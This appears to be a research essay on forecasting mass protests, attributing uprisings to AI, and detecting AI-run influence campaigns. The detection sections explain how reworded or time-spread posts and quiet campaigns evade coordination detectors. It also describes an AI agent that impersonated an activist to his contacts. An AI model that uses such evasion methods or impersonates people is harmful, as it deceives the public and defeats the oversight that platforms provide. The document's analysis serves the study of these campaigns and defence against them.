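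Simulated people could in principle supply the missing numbers. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) used language models to play 20,000 social media users in a repeat of a well-known Facebook experiment on voter turnout. As in the real experiment, messages showing which friends intended to vote worked better than plain reminders, and some of the effect spread to friends who had received no message. But the effects differed in size from the real ones. In the first city, a fall of 3.5 points brings out 40,000 protesters and a fall of 3.6 brings out nearly a million, so a simulation that gets only the direction right can't be used to predict which would happen.

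## Can a shift towards mass mobilization be detected early?

In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before revolution broke out in Russia, but it broke out within weeks. Three days before the monarchy fell, Britain's ambassador reported to London that the day's disorders were "nothing serious". Kuran collected these misjudgements alongside the ones about Iran. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), he argued that revolutions would go on surprising people because preference falsification hides the private preferences that decide them. He thought observers might still be able to identify vulnerable countries, but not predict when one would erupt.

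During the Arab Spring, the economist Daron Acemoglu told The Moscow Times (2011) that tipping points are by nature unpredictable, but that a country's hidden potential for rebellion has some predictive power once a critical period has begun.

Statistical models can identify fragile countries fairly well. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.95 for a model that looks 6 to 12 months ahead. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen case of instability as riskier than a randomly chosen stable case, so guessing would score 0.5. But the model's main predictors include population and income per person, which change slowly, and a model can score well by ranking fragile countries above stable ones without identifying when instability will occur. The model also predicts political instability in general, which includes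 much besides mass protest.

### Forecasting ordinary protests

Timing is easier to forecast when protests happen every week and organizers announce them. From November 2012, a system called EMBERS read tweets, news, blogs and Facebook event pages from ten Latin American countries and emailed about 40 warnings a day to the US intelligence research agency that funded it. Each warning gave the expected date, place and reason for a protest, and the type of protester. *'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reported that 69% of warnings matched a protest and 82% of protests had a matching warning. An independent group scored the warnings against newspaper reports.

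The average lead time was 8.9 days, but the researchers measured it to the day a newspaper reported the protest. In their example, EMBERS issued a warning on 27 December about a protest in Quito that took place on 2 January and was reported on 5 January. That counts as nine days' notice, although the protest was six days away. The basic rule for matching warnings to protests was also generous, since it required only the right country and a date within seven days. One of the system's five models searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" near a future date, so some of the protests were already public knowledge.

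Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested how well EMBERS predicted surges in protests well above the usual level, compared with a method that assumed recent rates would continue. EMBERS did better in months of major uprisings, such as June 2013 in Brazil, and about equally well in ordinary months. It closely tracked the growing number of protests in Brazil, but this is easier to do once a wave of protests has started than to predict the wave beforehand.

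The best-known forecasting systems running today predict armed violence. Each week, ACLED, which records political violence and protest worldwide, forecasts battles, explosions and attacks on civilians for the next six four-week periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system uses data on past protests and riots but does not predict new ones. *VIEWS*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, predicts deaths in armed conflict 1 to 36 months ahead. ACLED also maps countries where the current week's demonstrations depart from the historical norm, which helps people notice a change that has already begun.

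Protest forecasting is still uncommon, as Oswald (2026) notes in *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*. Oswald predicted monthly protests in 93 autocracies from edits to 48 Wikipedia pages about each country, on subjects such as censorship and women's rights. Adding the edits to a record of past protests often improved the forecasts. But every model made larger errors for 2019 than for the other test years. That may also have been the year when accurate forecasts mattered most, because mass movements helped bring down long-serving presidents in Algeria and Sudan.

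### What language models add

Protesters block Bolivia's main roads on about 40% of days. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) forecasts these roadblocks one to seven days ahead by combining seasonal patterns with news headlines, which small language models convert into numbers. The next-day forecasts had an AUC of 0.677, and their probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.247 for seasonal patterns alone. Predicting a 40% chance every day would give an error of about 0.24, so the headlines helped only slightly.

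General-purpose language models did poorly on a related task in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026). Given only a country's name and a 30-day period, they had to predict whether deaths in armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage. GPT-4o predicted no rises in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five that occurred. A simple statistical formula based on eleven facts about recent violence did better overall, and giving the language models recent event counts lowered their overall scores.

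Both models' answers reflected each country's reputation more than recent events, which is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting surprises. Iran, for example, had a reputation for stability in 1977, shortly before its revolution. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Protest is easier to forecast once an uprising has begun. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that models could predict the next day's protest activity well, mostly from recent visible brutality by the state. The data came from the revolution itself, so these models could not have predicted its start.

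### Slowing down before a tipping point

As a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers who study lakes, forests and the climate use this effect, called critical slowing down, as a warning sign. It might also work for mass mobilization, without any knowledge of people's intentions.

Granovetter's equation shows why this could happen in a crowd. At a stable equilibrium, the slope of F is below 1 and equals the share of a small disturbance that remains after one round. Suppose good weather brings out 100 extra people in a large city where the mean threshold is 25%. If the standard deviation of thresholds is 10 points, turnout is 21 people above normal in the next round and 4 above normal in the one after. If it is 12 points, turnout is 72 above normal and then 52.

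Chance events disturb turnout all the time. If λ is the share of a disturbance that remains, each round's deviation from equilibrium is λ times the last one plus a new shock. The correlation between one round's deviation and the next, called autocorrelation, is then λ. The variance of turnout is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − λ². Both rise as the population approaches the jump near 12.2:

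| Standard deviation of thresholds (points) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where participation settles (%) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Disturbance left after one round (%) | 21 | 39 | 72 | 91 |
| Variance of turnout (variance of shocks = 1) | 1.05 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.8 |

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) lists rising variance and autocorrelation among the signs that many complex systems share before an abrupt change. An observer could in principle see these signs in a record of turnout, without knowing anyone's threshold.

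The best evidence for early detection comes from lakes, and *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. In one experiment, researchers altered a lake's food web, and warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake finished changing. In another, researchers stopped adding nutrients when the signs passed a preset level, and a developing cyanobacteria bloom reversed. In five well-documented natural changes, indicators often gave warning, sometimes years ahead, but they agreed poorly with one another.

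### Has anyone seen it in protests?

No published study appears to have found this slowing before a real uprising. *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (Kuehn, Martens and Romero, 2013) looked for it in about 476 million tweets from the second half of 2009. The variance and autocorrelation of hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas rose before each holiday. This need not mean that anything was becoming less stable, because people talk more about a holiday as its known date approaches, and larger counts usually fluctuate more. The researchers deliberately chose events with known dates as a first test, and wrote that showing Egypt's 2011 revolution had been foreseeable was far beyond research at the time.

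Braha (2023), in *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time*, fitted a statistical model to yearly records of unrest in 170 countries from 1946 to 2017. Most countries seemed to alternate between distinct phases, some calmer and some more turbulent. In Egypt, the model classified the unrest of 1986 and 1992–93 as spikes within a calm phase, and that of late 2010 as the start of a turbulent one. This classification used the whole record, including later events that nobody could have known about at the time. Braha left open whether variance or autocorrelation rises before a change of phase, and suggested that daily data could help answer this.

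### When there would be no warning

Slower recovery from disturbances can warn of a gradual approach to a tipping point, but a sudden shock can push a population past it from a position that looks safe. In the city with a standard deviation of 10, lowering every threshold by 5 points overnight brings nearly everyone out within eight rounds, even though disturbances would have faded at the usual rate until that night. Observers might notice if AI lowered thresholds there by 3 points over several years, because the share of a disturbance left after one round would climb from 21% to 61%. A false report that changed perceived turnout in an afternoon would give them no such warning. In Southport, for example, the first riot came the day after the killings.

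Gradual changes can also be hard to detect in the available data. With 50 weekly counts, an autocorrelation of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.14, so a rise to 0.39 could easily be chance. A rise to 0.72 would be clear, but by then the standard deviation of thresholds is only 0.2 points from the value at which the jump occurs. The 50 counts are useful only if conditions stay roughly the same for most of a year.

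There may be no fluctuations to measure under a government that people fear. In Kuran's society with a tipping point of 20%, everybody supports the government in public. If hardly anyone has a threshold just above zero, a lone protester attracts nobody and turnout returns to zero at once. The society looks perfectly stable by this measure because slowing depends on the slope of F at the current level of participation, not on its shape at 20%.

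Early detection may also depend on how much people's thresholds vary. Krueger and colleagues point out that Granovetter's model has the same structure as a model of a bundle of fibres under a growing load, in which the surviving fibres take on the load of those that snap. A bundle of nearly identical fibres can collapse without any smaller breaks beforehand, whereas in a moderately varied bundle the partial breaks get bigger as collapse approaches. By analogy, a series of growing protests that each die down might be a warning if people's thresholds vary moderately, but there might be no such warning if their thresholds are very similar.

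False warnings are also possible. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and autocorrelation can both rise with no tipping point nearby, because successive outside shocks have become more alike. An election campaign could have this effect, since one week's news resembles the last. The same paper adds that the warning signs work only if researchers measure something closely tied to the part of the system that is losing stability. Counts of angry posts may not track that part closely, especially if AI-run accounts write some of them. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that parts of a system that recover quickly can hide the weakening of another part until the tipping point is very close.

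### Asking people about their thresholds

A more direct approach is to ask people every month whether they would join a protest of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 others. The answers would give a rough picture of F. Lazzaro and colleagues did something similar with lotteries, but nobody appears to have tracked a population this way before an uprising.

Sample size would not be the main difficulty. The share of people with thresholds of ten or lower differs by slightly less than two percentage points between Granovetter's crowds, whose thresholds have standard deviations of 12 and 13. Two surveys of 5,000 people each would usually detect that difference if everyone answered accurately. Small errors in the measured distribution might not matter much either, since Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in people's behaviour helps large crowds get past small gaps in their thresholds.

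People are poor judges of what they will do. In Hong Kong in 2016, about 17% of the students surveyed planned to march and 3% did. If people exaggerated their willingness by two points more in one month than in another, the error would be as large as the difference between Granovetter's two crowds.

People may also be afraid to answer. A list experiment like the one in Hong Kong offers some protection, but it is much less precise than a direct question. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. Reliably detecting a five-point change between two surveys would take well over 12,000 people in each.

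Researchers can also ask people for their own view and what share of others they think agree. If 70% privately want a new government but the typical guess is 30%, a public event that revealed the true figure could change what many people do at once. Such a gap is probably the best available sign that the kind of surprise Kuran describes is possible. But people may not act on what they learn, or may react by staying at home, as some of the Hong Kong students did, so the gap is not a forecast. A monthly survey could also miss the event. Nepal's organizers opened their Discord server the night before the protest, and the prime minister resigned two days later.

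### Why most alarms would be false

Mass uprisings would be hard to detect early even with a good detector, because they are rare. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer experiments that test Kuran's explanation of why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare.

Suppose that mass mobilization begins in 5 of every 1,000 city-weeks (one city watched for one week), and that a detector catches 80% of these cases but wrongly flags 5% of the other city-weeks. Over 1,000 city-weeks, it would raise 4 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right. If the same detector were used on an event as common as Bolivia's roadblocks, which would occur on 400 of every 1,000 days, it would raise 320 correct alarms and 30 false ones, and 91% would be right. A system that detects ordinary protests reliably could therefore still give mostly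 false warnings of an uprising.

An alarm that is right 7% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated chance of mass mobilization about fifteenfold, from 0.5% to 7%. That might justify sending a mediator or a reporter, but it would not justify arresting anyone. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.4% of quiet weeks.

Alarms would be more reliable if observers knew which places were vulnerable. If they could narrow the 1,000 city-weeks to 200 that included four of the five mobilizations, about a quarter of the detector's alarms would be correct, but it would miss the fifth mobilization because it fell outside the monitored city-weeks. Requiring two detectors to agree would make 56% of alarms correct across all 1,000 city-weeks, but only if their mistakes were independent, and two systems that read the same news will often make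 the same mistakes.

An 80% detection rate is also very hard to establish. A detector that caught four of five past uprisings could have a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. Researchers can't simply collect more cases, and older uprisings happened when people communicated differently.

Acting on a warning can make its accuracy even harder to judge. Ramakrishnan and colleagues hoped that governments would use forecasts to address grievances before people protested. If a government did so and the organizers called off the march, a correct warning would look like a false alarm. Publishing the warning would also lead people to expect a large crowd, which could bring some out and keep others at home.

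## What would show that AI was the cause, and who should watch for it?

To show that AI brought people out to protest, a researcher has to estimate how many would have come without it. If a city filled with protesters tomorrow, many of them would probably have used a chatbot that week, and some would have read posts from fake accounts, but neither fact would show that AI was the cause.

It may not be possible to say what percentage of an uprising AI caused. In the invented city with a mean threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, thresholds must fall by about 3.6 points before the population tips. Suppose a scandal lowers every threshold by 3 points and AI lowers them by another 1. Nearly everyone protests. The scandal alone would have brought out 2.6% of the city, and AI alone 1.1%. The uprising needed both, so it can't be divided into a percentage caused by each.

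### Places and days without AI

Companies often launch AI tools in some countries or languages before others. If protests become more common where a tool has launched but not where it hasn't, AI is a plausible cause, because a recession or a national scandal would have affected both. Developers have the launch dates and the number of users in each place, and ACLED publishes records of protests. But companies choose where to launch, so researchers would need a tool's spread to depend partly on chance. The VK study was convincing because VK's early spread depended partly on which cities happened to have students at Durov's university when he was there.

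Tipping makes these comparisons harder. Suppose a tool reaches 50 cities, and nearly everyone protests in one and no one does in the other 49. Average turnout rises by 2 percentage points, but the standard error is also 2 points, so an ordinary statistical test would find no significant effect. Researchers would need to examine extreme cases as well as the average. News of that uprising might also set off protests in cities that don't have the tool yet, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it was.

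Outages offer a cleaner comparison, because servers usually fail for reasons unrelated to politics. If marches shrank when a popular chatbot failed that morning, people were probably relying on it for logistics. An outage would reveal little about persuasion, since losing access to a chatbot doesn't reverse the opinions people formed while using it. Developers know when and where each outage occurred, and phone companies hold hourly location data that could show crowd sizes. Few outages coincide with a march, so a study would have to combine data from many outages.

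Longer interruptions are more informative, but their effects are harder to isolate. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority intervened, but people could get around the block with virtual private networks. If a government blocks a chatbot because people are protesting, the block can't be used to measure the chatbot's effect on protest.

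### Experiments and repeated surveys

A platform could settle some questions by experiment. It might show an AI-written reminder about a lawful march to users in randomly chosen cities, then compare attendance. If it varied the share of users who got the reminder, as Bursztyn and colleagues varied the share of students who got their offer, the results would also show whether the effect spread to people who hadn't seen it. It couldn't ethically test encouragement to riot this way. Since only the platform can run such experiments and it alone holds the results, outside researchers should fix the analysis in advance and receive the data directly.

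Surveys can help to show how AI had its effect. A monthly survey about thresholds could go to the same people each time and also ask which AI tools they used, how many others they expected at a protest and, later, whether they went. Threshold models suggest that different causes would leave different patterns:

| Cause | Willingness to join a crowd of a given size | Perceived turnout | Where the change appears |
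|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by AI | Rises | Little change at first | People who talked to the AI |
| False reports of a crowd | No change | Rises above the true figure | People who saw the reports |
| AI help with logistics | No change | Little change | Willing AI users, who turn up more often |
| A scandal or price rise | Rises | May rise | AI users and non-users alike |
| Ordinary organizing | May rise | Rises, fairly accurately | Members of a union, church or group of friends |

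Real cases would be harder to interpret, because people who are already angry about a scandal may then ask a chatbot about it. People also can't report talking to a fake account if they thought it was a person. Pollsters would need respondents' permission to match survey answers with records held by platforms and AI companies.

The surveys must record what people do as well as what they think. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people said they learned from a version of the conversation had a correlation of 0.87 with its effect on attitudes, but −0.15 with its effect on signing. In the second experiment, all eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 percentage points, including the one that changed attitudes least, which raised support for the petition by only 0.02 standard deviations. Safety testers who measured only attitudes could therefore have judged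 a strategy harmless when it was very good at getting people to act.

### Spotting accounts that share an operator

Detection software searches for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. Such accounts may post the same text, share the same link within an hour, or repeatedly post in the same minutes. The software connects each suspicious pair, and a group with many strong connections stands out.

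These signals still catch careless operators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that was exposed because it published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. But a language model can word every post differently, leaving no repeated text to find.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much this matters. They planted AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 fake channels among up to 195 real Telegram channels, many of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing an invented claim. The researchers knew exactly which channels were fake, which is rarely possible with real campaigns. Their results, as AUC scores (guessing scores 0.5), were:

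| Signal | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Software that compared meaning worked well on reworded posts, even when half the fake channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It had trouble with quiet campaigns because a channel's score depends on the share of its posts that match those of other channels. For each pair of channels, the software divides the number of matching posts by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts the two channels published. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest results. If all the campaign posts match, a fake channel with four of them among 14 daily posts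 scores 5 × 4/14, or about 1.43. With one among 11, it scores 0.45. In one week of July 2025, the typical real channel scored 0.14 and a tenth of real channels scored above 0.44, so a quiet campaign is hard to tell from the most repetitive real channels.

Despite an AUC of 0.87, the ten channels the software ranked most suspicious included, on average, less than one fake. To catch 80% of the fakes in that campaign, the software also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32 real channels for eight fakes. At the same rates, if there were ten fakes among 10,000 channels, it would flag about 1,660 real channels to catch eight fakes.

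The mistakes also fell unevenly across political groups. At that setting, the software flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. A different method, based on shared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the June 2025 war. Eight channels are too few for a reliable rate, but the choice of method clearly affects which groups are flagged.

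Many published accuracy figures for bot detectors are probably too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that tests should include genuine users who post as often as bots do, and should use newer data than the detector was trained on, because detectors often fail as fake personas change. Real movements are especially hard to classify. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that shared identity and emotion can make people post in sync without any plan. Thousands of protesters using one hashtag in the same hour may look more coordinated than a group of AI agents that spread their posts over time.

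Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried something similar, using AI agents for the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. The agents wrote so similarly that the typical ordinary channel scored 6.1 instead of 0.14. Simulations will need more varied agents before researchers can use them to estimate how well a detector would work on a real platform.

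In the same simulation, some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words. In each run of one campaign, the software wrongly flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels, 11 of which had done this. A detector may therefore mistake people whom a campaign has persuaded for the people running it.

### What AI companies can see

An AI company can see an operator at work, which a social media platform usually can't. The Russians behind the fake research centre in Latin America used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded from these reports that the Russians probably controlled the centre. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that operatives' updates to their bosses revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

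Anthropic found one operation that bears directly on how people decide to join a protest. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they weren't talking to him. The agent was posing as a friend, and friends seem to draw people into protests. Nobody has reported whether the conversations affected anyone's decision to protest.

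Companies see much less of what happens outside their own products. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI could see operators writing posts to promote the think tank IBI, but its models hadn't produced the articles on IBI's website. OpenAI also couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent IBI. It has noted elsewhere that operators may use different AI models at different stages. Banned users can also move to open models that no company monitors, and *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that some have.

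Even complete records of an operation would not show its effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads and whether it gets a public response, not how many people act on it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that used invented personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States, but the influencer might have said the same things without their encouragement.

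Company policies ban covert campaigns more clearly than they limit persuasive ability. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits coordinated fake accounts and the profiling of activists. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its main safety framework tracks and left it to usage rules, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. The code's definition covers effects on people's behaviour as well as their beliefs, which gives companies a reason to test for both.

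Some tests measure neither. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes how Anthropic scored its Claude Mythos Preview model on the share of 70 criteria it met while running simulated campaigns. The model needed substantial human direction, and the version with full safety training refused almost everything. Such a test can help estimate what an operator could automate, but it can't show whether anyone would respond. Persuasion tests would also miss errors that aren't attempts to persuade, such as Grok's misdating of footage of the Boston rally.

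### A shared observatory

Since each company sees only part of an operation, Schroeder and colleagues propose a distributed "AI Influence Observatory". Universities, non-governmental organizations and international bodies would agree on standards of evidence, pool limited data in ways that protect privacy, and publish verified reports. Journalists and whistleblowers would contribute information missing from the technical data. Regulators could use the observatory's findings, but it would not punish anyone.

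Sharing information helps. Anthropic followed up a tip from OpenAI and found a Kenyan operation that produced batches of 50 posts designed to look like spontaneous public opinion. An independent body would also be more credible than a company investigating its own product or a government that blames protests on foreign bots. It could also help a movement prove that a crowd was real.

The proposal is less clear about who would run the observatory. In the main description, a network of independent groups does the work, but in the article's closing paragraph, governments launch it. A government that pays for the observatory might pressure it during a protest against that government. The observatory would also depend on companies for data. Schroeder and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to give the account's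 owner a way to contest the flag. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society.

Verified reports would usually arrive too late to serve as warnings. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted as early as December 2025, whereas Nepal's prime minister resigned the day after the first shootings. The observatory would be more useful for working out what had happened, but only if it paid for surveys and experiments as well as counting fake accounts.

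Publicizing suspected swarms can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust, and that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots. In UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy*, their co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown says that declining trust in unknown voices could make it harder for grassroots messages to get through. A badly supported report could therefore weaken a real movement, just as a swarm was meant to.

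### Warning the police as well

The main objection to this monitoring is that a government could use early detection of mobilization to decide where to send the police. Peaceful assembly is a human right, and matching the survey described above to people's chatbot records would identify those closest to joining a protest.

Governments already use AI for this sort of work. Anthropic reports that an Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, then chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. Axios reports that after Anthropic intervened, Mali ran its system locally with other models.

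One could reply that such governments will build these tools anyway, and that warnings can save lives. English police prepared for the gatherings of 7 August 2024 because they had seen the list of targets. But that list was public, and they didn't need to know how willing each citizen was to riot. Several safeguards would limit the danger, at some cost to detection:

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What detection loses |
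|---|---|---|
| Publish only totals for large areas | Identifying individuals | Small beginnings |
| Wait months before publishing | Stopping a planned march | Early warning |
| Have an independent body hold the data | Routine police access | Speed, and data that companies won't share |
| Watch covert AI operators, not protesters | Tracking ordinary participants | Real movements and honest chatbot errors |

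Totals can hide who is taking part while still showing where, so police could close the square where a protest is forming. Publishers can add random noise to protect small groups, but this also hides the slowing that may precede a tipping point. In the invented city, the warning sign is a rise in autocorrelation from 0.21 to 0.72. Noise with twice the variance of the ordinary shocks to turnout would reduce this to a rise from 0.07 to 0.37. A monitor that ignored groups of fewer than 1,000 people would also have missed the 217 who were online the night before Nepal's uprising.

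A study of what caused a protest loses almost no validity if it is done six months later, so researchers can find out whether AI brings people onto the streets without anyone building a live protest detector. Having an independent body hold the data works only where courts and officials respect that arrangement, and a later government could still seize the data. Deleting names once the records have been matched would reduce that risk, but researchers could then no longer track the same people from one protest to the next.

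Live monitoring seems best used to watch for covert operators, because AI companies and platforms can do much of this by looking for deception, without trying to find out who plans to protest. It would have caught little that mattered in Nepal or Southport, where real people did most of the organizing and rioting. It also involves ordinary users, because detectors compare everyone's posts and flag some genuine groups. People should be able to find out that a platform has flagged them and appeal before it restricts their accounts.

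The MEK operation shows how hard the choice can be. It deceived the activist's contacts, but it also belonged to an opposition movement whose supporters inside Iran could face prison. An observatory could warn the contacts privately and describe the method publicly without identifying anyone in the country, but outside researchers would have less evidence to check the observatory's conclusions.
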